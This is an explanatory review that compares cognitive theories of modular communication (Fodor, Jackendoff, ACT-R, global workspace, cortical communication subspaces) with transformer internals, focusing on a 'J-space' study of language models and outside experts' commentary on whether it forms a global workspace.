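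The linguist Ray Jackendoff argues that modules can work together without a common code. In *Foundations of Language* (2002), he distinguishes modules that build structures in a single format from interface modules, which connect two formats. The word "bank", for example, has a sound structure made up of speech sounds and syllables, a grammatical structure that marks it as a singular noun, and a conceptual structure that represents an institution that holds money. Interface modules link these structures. A word is itself a small part of the interface, because it connects a sound, a grammatical category and a meaning.

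An interface translates only some of what each side contains. Grammar has rules for nouns but none that apply only to nouns beginning with *b*, so the interface doesn't need to pass that detail from sound structure to grammar. The units of speech also don't always match the units of grammar. In "This is the cat that chased the rat that ate the cheese", the grammatical phrase beginning "the cat" runs to the end of the sentence, but speakers usually pause after "cat" and "rat".

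As with private codes, the number of links would grow quickly if every pair of formats needed its own, but Jackendoff can reply that a mind needs only some of them. People have no obvious use for a direct link between smells and verb endings, for example. It is harder for him to explain how people combine information from systems that have no interface with each other.

Carruthers argues that natural language connects the modules. A sentence can combine the results of several modules, and when a person "hears" it in inner speech, other modules can process it as if someone else had said it. One piece of evidence comes from *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition* (Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson, 1999). Adults saw an object hidden in a corner of a small rectangular room with one coloured wall, then turned round with their eyes closed until they were disoriented. They normally found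 the correct corner by combining the shape of the room with the colour of the wall. But if they had to repeat speech at the same time, they often also searched the opposite corner, which has the same shape. Repeating a rhythm did not have this effect.

Language may be one way to combine results from different modules, but people seem to have others. Ratliff and Newcombe (2008), in *Is Language Necessary for Human Spatial Reorientation?*, found that people could use the coloured wall to reorient themselves while repeating speech if they received explicit instructions or were in a larger room. A spatial task without words interfered with reorientation at least as much as repeating speech did.

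### ACT-R's buffers

ACT-R, a theory of the mind that also runs as a computer program, restricts communication between modules much more than a blackboard does. Anderson, Bothell and colleagues (2004) describe it in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*. It has modules for vision, hearing, memory, current goals, hand movements and speech, among others. Each communicates with the rest of the system through a buffer that holds only one chunk, a small set of labelled values such as "place: bank, day: unknown". A central system of if–then rules reads the buffers. Several rules may match the buffers' contents, but only one can act at a time, and each takes about 50 milliseconds.

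Suppose the system has already understood your friend's question and stored it as a chunk in the buffer for the current problem. It could then answer as follows:

1. A rule finds that the day is unknown and asks memory for it.
2. Memory places "today: Sunday" in its buffer.
3. A second rule copies "Sunday" into the problem chunk and asks memory when banks close.
4. Memory replaces "today: Sunday" with "banks: closed on Sundays".
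5. A third rule compares the two buffers and tells the speech module to say "No".

If step 3 had not copied the day, the new memory would have overwritten it before the system could use it. The three rules take about 150 milliseconds in total, not counting the two retrievals and speaking. The modules can work in parallel, so you can keep watching the street while memory searches for an answer. But the rules have access only to the chunk that memory returns, not to the search.

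The chunks provide a common outer form, as the hypotheses on the blackboard did, but the rules must contain all the knowledge about which buffer should influence which. ACT-R can learn new rules from experience, but it still needs a rule that matches the situation before it can combine results from two modules.

### The global workspace

Global workspace theory also limits how much the modules can share, but it gives the selected content to all of them at once. Baars (1988), in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, proposed that specialised processes work unconsciously and compete for access to a workspace. The winner's content becomes available to the others, and this is what makes it conscious. Dehaene and Naccache developed a version based on neurons in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2001) and summarise its current form in a recent commentary, Dehaene and Naccache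 (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

In the neuronal version of global workspace theory, the workspace is a network of neurons with long connections. It extends throughout the brain but is densest in the prefrontal and parietal cortex and in higher areas of the temporal cortex. The network amplifies one representation, keeps it active and shares it with processors across the cortex. These include processors for speech, so people can usually report what they are conscious of.

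If you are reading a message on your phone when your friend asks about the bank, the message and the question compete to enter the workspace. If the question wins, its meaning becomes available to memory, vision, planning and speech, so the system doesn't have to identify in advance which of them can help. Memory supplies the day and the usual opening times, and "the bank is closed" then enters the workspace. Speech can use it to answer, and planning can use it to suggest a cash machine.

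Dehaene and Naccache name two main signs of such a workspace in the brain, one of which is ignition. About 250 milliseconds after a stimulus that people notice, activity suddenly increases, spreads and sustains itself across many connected regions, including those that first processed the stimulus. A stimulus too weak to notice causes only local activity that soon dies away. At the threshold of noticing, the same image can produce the strong response on some trials and the weak one on others, with few responses in between.

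The other sign is limited capacity. People who concentrate on one thing can miss another in plain view, such as a person in a gorilla costume. When two tasks require attention at almost the same time, the second can be delayed by hundreds of milliseconds. On this account, the workspace can hold only one representation at a time, even though many modules work in parallel.

The evidence for ignition is mixed. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the Cogitate Consortium (2025) tested predictions that supporters of both theories had agreed to in advance. The workspace theory predicted a second ignition when an image disappeared, because the content of consciousness changes at that moment. The researchers mostly did not find one. They could read some properties of the images from prefrontal activity, but not others that people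 had consciously seen.

Workspace theorists also have to explain how every receiving module can use the same message. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the human workspace acquired something like a language of thought, in which patterns of neural activity behave like symbols that people can combine. Such a language would give the modules a common code, but the hypothesis is specifically about human thought, and broadcasting alone does not require such a language.

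The table compares the six proposals.

| Proposal | Who writes | In what format | Who can read | What limits the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor's modules | perceptual and language modules | shallow results, such as words or "dog" | central systems | encapsulation |
| Enzyme model | any module | representations with tags | any module whose template fits | the templates |
| Hearsay-II | any knowledge source | rated hypotheses at several levels | any knowledge source that uses that level | the scheduler |
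| Interface modules | an interface module | the format of the receiving module | modules that use that format | partial translation |
| ACT-R | each module in its own buffer, and the rules | chunks | the central rules | one chunk per buffer, one rule at a time |
| Global workspace | the winner of a competition | possibly a language of thought | all connected processors | one content at a time |

### Communication subspaces in the cortex

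These theories describe functions but mostly don't explain how one group of neurons could send only some of its results to another. In *Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace*, Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues (2019) looked for an answer in V1 and V2, two areas of the monkey visual cortex. V1 is the first cortical area to process most visual input, and V2 receives much of its input from V1.

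The researchers recorded neurons in V1 and V2 at the same time while anaesthetised monkeys viewed striped patterns. A neuron responds slightly differently each time the same pattern appears. To study these fluctuations, the researchers subtracted each neuron's average response to each pattern, then tried to predict what remained in V2 from what remained in V1. The subtraction removes any similarity that arises only because both areas respond to the same stripes.

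They also set aside some V1 neurons as a second target, matched to the V2 neurons in number and firing rates. This let them compare communication between areas with communication inside V1, using the same V1 neurons as the source. Write $X$ for the source activity and $Y$ for the target activity, with one row for each moment and one column for each neuron. The model is

$$Y \approx XB, \qquad \mathrm{rank}(B) \le m.$$

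The matrix $B$ contains the weights from each source neuron to each target neuron. The prediction may use at most $m$ dimensions of source activity. Statisticians call this method reduced-rank regression. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2025) introduces it for neuroscientists.

For example, suppose V1 has three neurons and V2 has two. The first V2 neuron responds to the sum of the first two V1 neurons, and the second responds to twice that sum. If the V1 neurons change by $(1, 1, 0)$, the V2 neurons change by $(2, 4)$. If they change by $(1, -1, 0)$ or $(0, 0, 5)$, nothing changes in V2. One dimension of V1 activity, the sum of the first two neurons, is enough to predict both V2 neurons, and the other two dimensions are private to V1. V2 gets input from both of the first two V1 neurons, but its activity changes only when their sum does.

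In the recordings, the V1 population predicted about 15% of the variation in V2 and 13% of that in the V1 target. Most of the rest may reflect random firing and input from unrecorded neurons. The two targets differed more in how many dimensions of V1 activity were needed to predict them, which averaged 2.2 for V2 and 3.5 for the V1 target.

V2's activity was more complex than that of the V1 target, averaging 5.0 dimensions compared with 3.7, so simpler activity does not explain why V2 needed fewer dimensions. Leaving out the three most predictable neurons hardly changed the number of dimensions, so the result did not depend on a few such neurons. Semedo and colleagues call the part of V1 activity that predicts V2 a communication subspace. According to *Inter-Area Communication in the Brain* (2018), the thesis on this work, this subspace differs from the patterns in which V1 itself fluctuates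 most, so V2 does not simply follow V1's largest fluctuations.

Different brain areas could read different subspaces of the activity in the same population of neurons. V1 could then send a result to one area and not another by changing its pattern of activity, without changing its connections. *Principles of corticocortical communication* (Kohn, Jasper and colleagues, 2020) reviews this and other proposals for how the brain controls communication between areas. An older idea is that two areas communicate when their oscillations are synchronised.

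The exact number of dimensions is uncertain because it depends on how many neurons and trials researchers record. With 100 trials instead of 400, the method found about one dimension for each target. *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model* also raises the possibility that anaesthesia and simple striped images make the private part of V1 activity look larger than it is in normal vision. The subspace changed somewhat with the stimulus. When the stripes were turned by 90 degrees, the dimensions fitted to the original orientation predicted V2 activity about 75% as well as dimensions fitted to the new one.

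Predicting V2 activity from V1 activity does not show that V1 caused it. A third area could drive both, or V2 could influence V1. *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* therefore uses the more cautious term "additive interaction subspaces" for what this regression finds. *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas use different population activity* reports that the same neurons took part whether signals mainly went from V1 to higher areas or back, but that their patterns of activity differed. For V1 and V4, a higher visual area, dimensions identified soon after the stimulus appeared were poor predictors of later activity (a normalised correlation of 0.27). They were better predictors for V1 and V2 (0.62), where the shift towards feedback was slower.

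*Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas* provides causal evidence from mice. Researchers briefly silenced either V1 or the higher visual area LM while recording from the other. Silencing one area reliably changed activity in the other, but the set of affected neurons changed within 100 milliseconds. LM's influence on V1 changed even faster when the image predicted a reward. Channels between cortical areas can therefore depend on what the animal is doing, and a map of them made at one moment may be wrong the next.

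## Does a transformer have modules and a workspace?

A transformer resembles several of these proposals. Its heads and neurons specialise, as modules do, and they exchange results through a common store, as the knowledge sources of Hearsay-II did. These similarities do not by themselves show that the residual stream is a workspace, that the components are modules, or that they need translators to use one another's results.

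Outside experts disagree about how far such comparisons go. Anthropic invited some of them to comment on the J-space study. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three separate assessments, by Dehaene and Naccache; by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems; and by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind.

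### Is the residual stream a workspace?

The argument that it is has two premises:

1. Every later component can read the residual stream.
2. A workspace is a store that all processors can read.
3. The residual stream is therefore a workspace.

The first premise describes what the architecture permits. A neuron can learn to read any direction of the residual stream, but once trained, a neuron in GPT-2 small reads one direction and receives nothing from the 767 at right angles to it. In global workspace theory, by contrast, the winning content reaches all the processors.

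The second premise leaves out two parts of the theory that *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace* (2023) includes: limited capacity and competition for access. Nothing restricts access to the residual stream in this way. All twelve heads in a layer of GPT-2 small add their outputs to the stream, whatever it already contains. Interference and normalisation can make a crowded stream harder to read, but they don't select which outputs are added. The stream is more like Hearsay-II's blackboard without the scheduler.

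The argument is stronger for the J-space than for the stream, because the J-space holds only a few unrelated ideas at a time. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also found that new content displaces old content there. When a list of eight animals continued with colours, most of the animals disappeared from the lens after a single colour. In longer lists, made of blocks of 20 related words, a category stayed in the lens throughout its own block and disappeared within a few words of the next one. This pattern could come from competition for limited space, or from the model simply keeping track of the current topic.

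Interference between unrelated tasks is better evidence of a limit. The model could hold two concepts in the J-space at the same token, but it had difficulty solving a multi-step arithmetic problem while holding another concept. Dehaene and Naccache call the loss of performance moderate. Nobody has yet found the mechanism that selects what enters the J-space.

### Are specialised components modules?

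The second argument is equally short:

1. A module is a specialised part of a system.
2. Attention heads and neurons specialise.
3. They are therefore modules.

Some components of a transformer, such as induction heads, can reasonably be called modules on the broad definition that Barrett and Kurzban defend. But Bushnaq and colleagues found a single attention mechanism spread over several heads, so the boundaries of a module need not match those of a component.

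Fodor's definition also requires encapsulation, which low-rank reading may seem to provide. A head in GPT-2 small reads the residual stream through three matrices that each keep 64 dimensions. Apart from normalisation, its queries, keys and values together depend on at most 192 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so whatever other components write in the remaining dimensions does not affect the head.

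But encapsulation restricts which information can get into a module, and a head or neuron cannot restrict what other components write in the directions it reads. Suppose a neuron detects dates and reads only the first coordinate, where an early component writes 1 for the name of a month. If a component that tracks the topic adds 0.5 to this coordinate in historical texts, the neuron's input at "May" rises to 1.5. Information about the topic now affects the neuron, although its weights have not changed.

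The avoidant head pairs in Wang's map don't establish encapsulation either. Their coupling is weaker than expected by chance but not zero, and information can still pass from one head to the other through a third component.

A transformer has one strict form of encapsulation, imposed by the order of its layers. A component in layer 5 can't use a conclusion from layer 20, even if it would help, until the model has output that conclusion as a token. This is similar to Fodor's claim that beliefs can't influence perception. But the restriction applies equally to every component in layer 5, so it doesn't divide them into separate modules.

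Some of an attention head's intermediate steps are also inaccessible to other components, as is true of Fodor's modules. A head's output to the residual stream contains the information it fetched but not its attention weights, so later components can't directly read where it attended. The steps of a longer computation are more accessible, because each component in a circuit writes its result to the stream.

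The closest behavioural parallel to an encapsulated module comes from Sonnet 4.5, which continued a passage in Spanish after researchers had changed "Spanish" to "French" in the J-space. The change affected the rest of the system but not the process that continued the text, much as the Müller-Lyer illusion persists when the viewer knows that the lines are equal. But that process could still get the language from the passage itself. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues say they have no evidence of clearly encapsulated modules outside the J-space. To find one, researchers would have to change information that could help a suspected module, leave its usual input alone, and show across many texts that its output stays the same.

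### Do components need translators?

The case for translators starts from the variety of formats in a trained network:

1. Modules with different codes need translators to exchange results.
2. A transformer's components use different codes.
3. They therefore need translators.

The second premise is true in that some components use pointers and others use curves or J-lens vectors. The first is plausible for systems that developed separately, but training adjusts a transformer's writers and readers together. Suppose a component adds $a\,w$ to the stream, with $a > 0$, and a later neuron reads along $r$. Leaving out normalisation, the neuron's input is $z = a\,r^\top w$, and the gradients of the loss $L$ are

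$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = a\,L'(z)\,r, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r} = a\,L'(z)\,w.$$

If a larger input would reduce the loss, $L'(z)$ is negative, and gradient descent moves $w$ towards $r$ and $r$ towards $w$. Suppose $w = (0, 1)$ and $r = (1, 0)$, so the neuron receives nothing at first. With $a = 1$, $L'(z) = -1$ and a step size of 0.1, one step gives $w = (0.1, 1)$ and $r = (1, 0.1)$, and the input rises to 0.2. After a second step it is about 0.4, so the two components are developing a common code that they didn't have at the start.

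Components can still use their own codes internally. A head compares queries and keys in a 64-dimensional space that no other component reads, and its output matrix converts the result for the residual stream. The input and output matrices therefore do the translation, without separate interface modules. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) similarly expect that training explicit modules jointly will produce a shared language for their inputs and outputs, whatever each module uses internally.

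Joint training aligns only components that have to work together on the training text, which is probably why a model can identify John Lennon and still fail to look up his wife. Sometimes a model also needs extra steps to convert a result, as when Llama turns 14 into "February" or Sonnet copies a character count into the J-space. These steps serve the same function as Jackendoff's interface modules.

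Nanda uses the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to explain why many components might share one code for a concept. The text up to "Jordan" doesn't determine which fact will be needed, so the model retrieves "basketball", "Chicago" and others together. Many circuits may produce or use "basketball", so it is efficient for them to share a single direction for it. A circuit that gets the concept from only one other circuit can use a private direction.

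Nanda also suggests why the shared direction would resemble the word's output direction. Each training text involves only some of the circuits and may push their shared direction almost anywhere. If many texts push it slightly towards the word's output direction, those pushes add up while the others cancel. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues argue that a language model can act only by producing tokens, so a format close to its vocabulary needs little translation. They predict that models that can generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. Neither explanation has direct experimental support yet.

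Of the cognitive theories, Barrett's enzyme model is closest to this arrangement. A component's reading direction works like a template. The component responds to whatever matches it, without a router, and leaves its result for others to use. One matrix multiplication compares the stream with the reading vectors of all 3,072 neurons in a layer, so the number of comparisons is not a problem here.

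Transformer components also differ from enzymes in three ways. A neuron receives the sum of everything written along its reading direction, whereas a template accepts or rejects a whole representation. An enzyme changes the molecule it takes from the pool, but a component leaves the original in place and adds something to it. An enzyme can also act whenever a match appears, while a component in an ordinary transformer runs only once per token and misses any match that appears later.

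### Ignition

Dehaene and Naccache think a conscious machine would need both self-monitoring and global availability, which is the ability to select information for flexible use. They conclude that the J-space provides global availability. Its contents are few, reportable and useful for many tasks, while routine tasks can proceed without them. They see only preliminary signs of self-monitoring. For example, "damn" appears in the J-space when the model is told to suppress a thought and fails.

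They also note that J-space activity is "spiky", with a few strong values among many weak ones. Their idea of a language of thought predicts this pattern, because a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols would produce it. But sparse features of any kind would produce similar spikes, so the spikes are weak evidence for symbols.

Their main objection in the first draft was that the study had not demonstrated ignition, the sudden all-or-none entry of content into the workspace. Anthropic's researchers then added the experiment that blended the embeddings of two countries, using 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. The J-space part of the stream developed a sharp boundary between the two countries slightly earlier than the stream as a whole. Even with the most ambiguous blends, most sentences produced a clear preference for one country.

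Dehaene and Naccache accept that this looks like an all-or-none choice but consider full ignition unproven. The blend always contains a country, so the experiment tests which content is selected, not whether a faint stimulus enters the J-space at all. They propose showing a model the same image at different levels of contrast. If ignition occurs, the J-space should switch on at a threshold, while earlier layers respond gradually as contrast increases.

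A brain can respond strongly to a faint image on one trial and weakly on the next, but a transformer does the same computation each time it processes the same text. The two groups of responses in the blending experiment must therefore come from differences between sentences. The sharp boundary may not be specific to a workspace. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues cite work by Janiak and colleagues that found similar boundaries in middle-layer representations generally.

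### Can depth replace recurrence?

In the brain, loops between regions keep a selected thought active. A transformer runs its layers once in order for each token and does nothing between inputs. Dehaene and Naccache call this a key difference. For example, Claude has no equivalent of the spontaneous brain activity that sleep and anaesthesia disrupt.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues reply that depth can stand in for time. A recurrent network that applies the same function $F$ three times computes

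$$F(F(F(x))).$$

Three layers that each compute $F$ give the same result as a loop that applies $F$ three times, and layers with different weights can also compute things that the loop can't. Dehaene and Naccache grant that depth might play the role of the loop, since the intermediate results of mental arithmetic appear one after another in successive layers.

This equivalence shows what a transformer could compute, but training may not produce a transformer that does so. In Zhang and colleagues' eight-layer model, for example, the upper layers did not learn to look up every fact that the lower layers could. Depth can replace a loop only if training has put a function at every depth where the model needs it.

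A computation that needs more steps than the model has layers must continue through the tokens the model outputs. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, far less than a vector of 768 numbers can carry. People, by contrast, can apparently keep developing a thought without putting it into words.

Attention partly compensates, because a head can fetch information from any earlier position. The J-space therefore doesn't have to hold a thought from one token to the next, and Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues expect its contents to change more abruptly than those of a human workspace.

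Dehaene and Naccache suggested a relevant test. They say people and other animals can learn to link two stimuli separated by a second or two, but only with conscious access. In the version for language models, any sequence that starts with "violin" ends with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made the model worse at predicting "river" across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. If this result holds up, the J-space helps to connect distant words even though attention can reach the first word directly.

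The J-space also has no neurons of its own, whereas the neuronal workspace theory predicts specialised cells with long connections. Dehaene and Naccache consider this difference largely irrelevant to whether a machine could have the same function.

### How unified is the J-space?

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Some representations in the model are available for report and flexible reasoning.
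- Common mechanisms control how these representations become available and what they affect.
- These mechanisms also connect specialised modules and send the same information to all of them, as global workspace theory describes.

They find strong evidence for the first claim but only suggestive evidence for the second. Some J-space signals might serve arithmetic and others creative writing, through separate mechanisms. Shared broadcast heads would be evidence against this, but the researchers chose the heads by their average scores, so each may relay only part of the J-space.

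The third claim depends on the transformer having modules, and the study did not find any. A transformer may instead consist of many overlapping circuits of different sizes, in which case it is unclear what broadcasting to "all" of them would mean. Butlin and colleagues still accept "global workspace" as a reasonable name for the J-space.

They also warn that the lens may underestimate the workspace's capacity because it misses concepts that have no token of their own. Dehaene and Naccache, however, suspect that the lens counts some ideas several times.

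Nanda is convinced that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but takes no strong position on whether it is a global workspace. He and two collaborators repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They found similar but less distinct bands of layers and reproduced the results of a multilingual test and a test with misspelled words. They could not reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is weaker.

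On two-hop questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the bridge entity. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors are closely related. This replication therefore doesn't show that Qwen's later layers use the bridge entity to look up the answer.

The same group also found Chinese tokens for "what does it mean" in Qwen's J-space when a sentence was ambiguous. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. If the tokens cause other components to resolve the ambiguity, the J-space helps direct later processing, as a workspace should. Nanda calls the results preliminary, and steering may have damaged the model in other ways.

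### Function and experience

Whether a model has a workspace depends on how it uses information, and is a separate question from whether it has experiences. The philosopher Ned Block introduced terms for this distinction in 1995. Information is access-conscious if it is available for reasoning and control, while phenomenal consciousness is what an experience feels like. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues study only access consciousness.

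Dehaene and Naccache expect the second question to disappear once science has fully explained the first. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain. Researchers developed workspace theory by comparing conscious and unconscious processing in humans. All humans have living bodies, so these comparisons would not reveal whether experience also requires one.

Models' descriptions of their own experience don't settle the question either. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues deleted the most active J-lens directions in the earlier middle layers, Sonnet 4.5 described its stream of consciousness in flatter, more mechanical language. But its language also became flatter and more mechanical when it described how a person might feel on opening an unexpected letter. The J-space seems to help the model write about experience in general, whether or not the model has any.

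### Networks built with modules

Mixture-of-experts models replace a single MLP layer with many smaller networks, called experts. A router reads the stream at each token and chooses a few experts to run. Their combined write is

$$\Delta = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{chosen}} g_e(x)\,E_e(x),$$

where $E_e(x)$ is the output of expert $e$ and $g_e(x)$ is the weight the router gives it. The router is a learned answer to Fodor's routing problem, since it decides which specialist gets which input. But the experts are not encapsulated. Each reads the same stream and adds its output to it, so they compete for the chance to run but not for space in a limited store.

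Recurrent independent mechanisms (RIMs), which Goyal and colleagues proposed in 2019, separate the modules more thoroughly. Each module has its own state and weights. The modules compete to process each new input and exchange information through attention between pairs of modules.

In their 2021 paper, Goyal and colleagues replaced the pairwise exchange with a workspace of a few slots. Let the rows of $R$ be the modules' states and the rows of $M$ the contents of the slots. The write step is

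$$M \leftarrow \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(M W_q)(R W_k)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) R\,W_v.$$

Each slot uses its current contents as a query and takes in a mixture of the outputs of the modules that match it best. In one version, only a fixed number of modules can write at each step. All modules then read the slots through attention and update their states. The workspace's current contents therefore influence what enters next, which is one of the conditions Butlin and colleagues list for workspace theory.

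The workspace also reduces the number of comparisons. With 100 modules, pairwise attention needs 10,000 comparisons at each step, while writing to and reading from eight workspace slots needs 1,600 in total.

Goyal and colleagues tested the effect of capacity by training a modular network to predict the paths of bouncing balls. The table shows how well the network kept the balls in separate modules (higher is better) and its prediction error (lower is better).

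| Workspace | Separation of balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| None (pairwise exchange) | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

A workspace with two slots did worse than no workspace, and most of the benefit disappeared with ten slots. This supports the idea that limited capacity can help modules to specialise, at least in a small network on a simple task. RIMs with a workspace also did better than ordinary RIMs on Atari games. Over 36 pairs of games learned one after the other, the median improvement was 13% on the first game and 11% on the second.

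The gain was much smaller when transformers had to track a hidden object in videos. Accuracy was 71.3% with a workspace and 70.8% without, a difference about as large as the reported uncertainty. In these transformers, the "specialists" were positions in the input, which all used the same weights. The workspace made parts of a video compete with one another, rather than attention heads or neurons.
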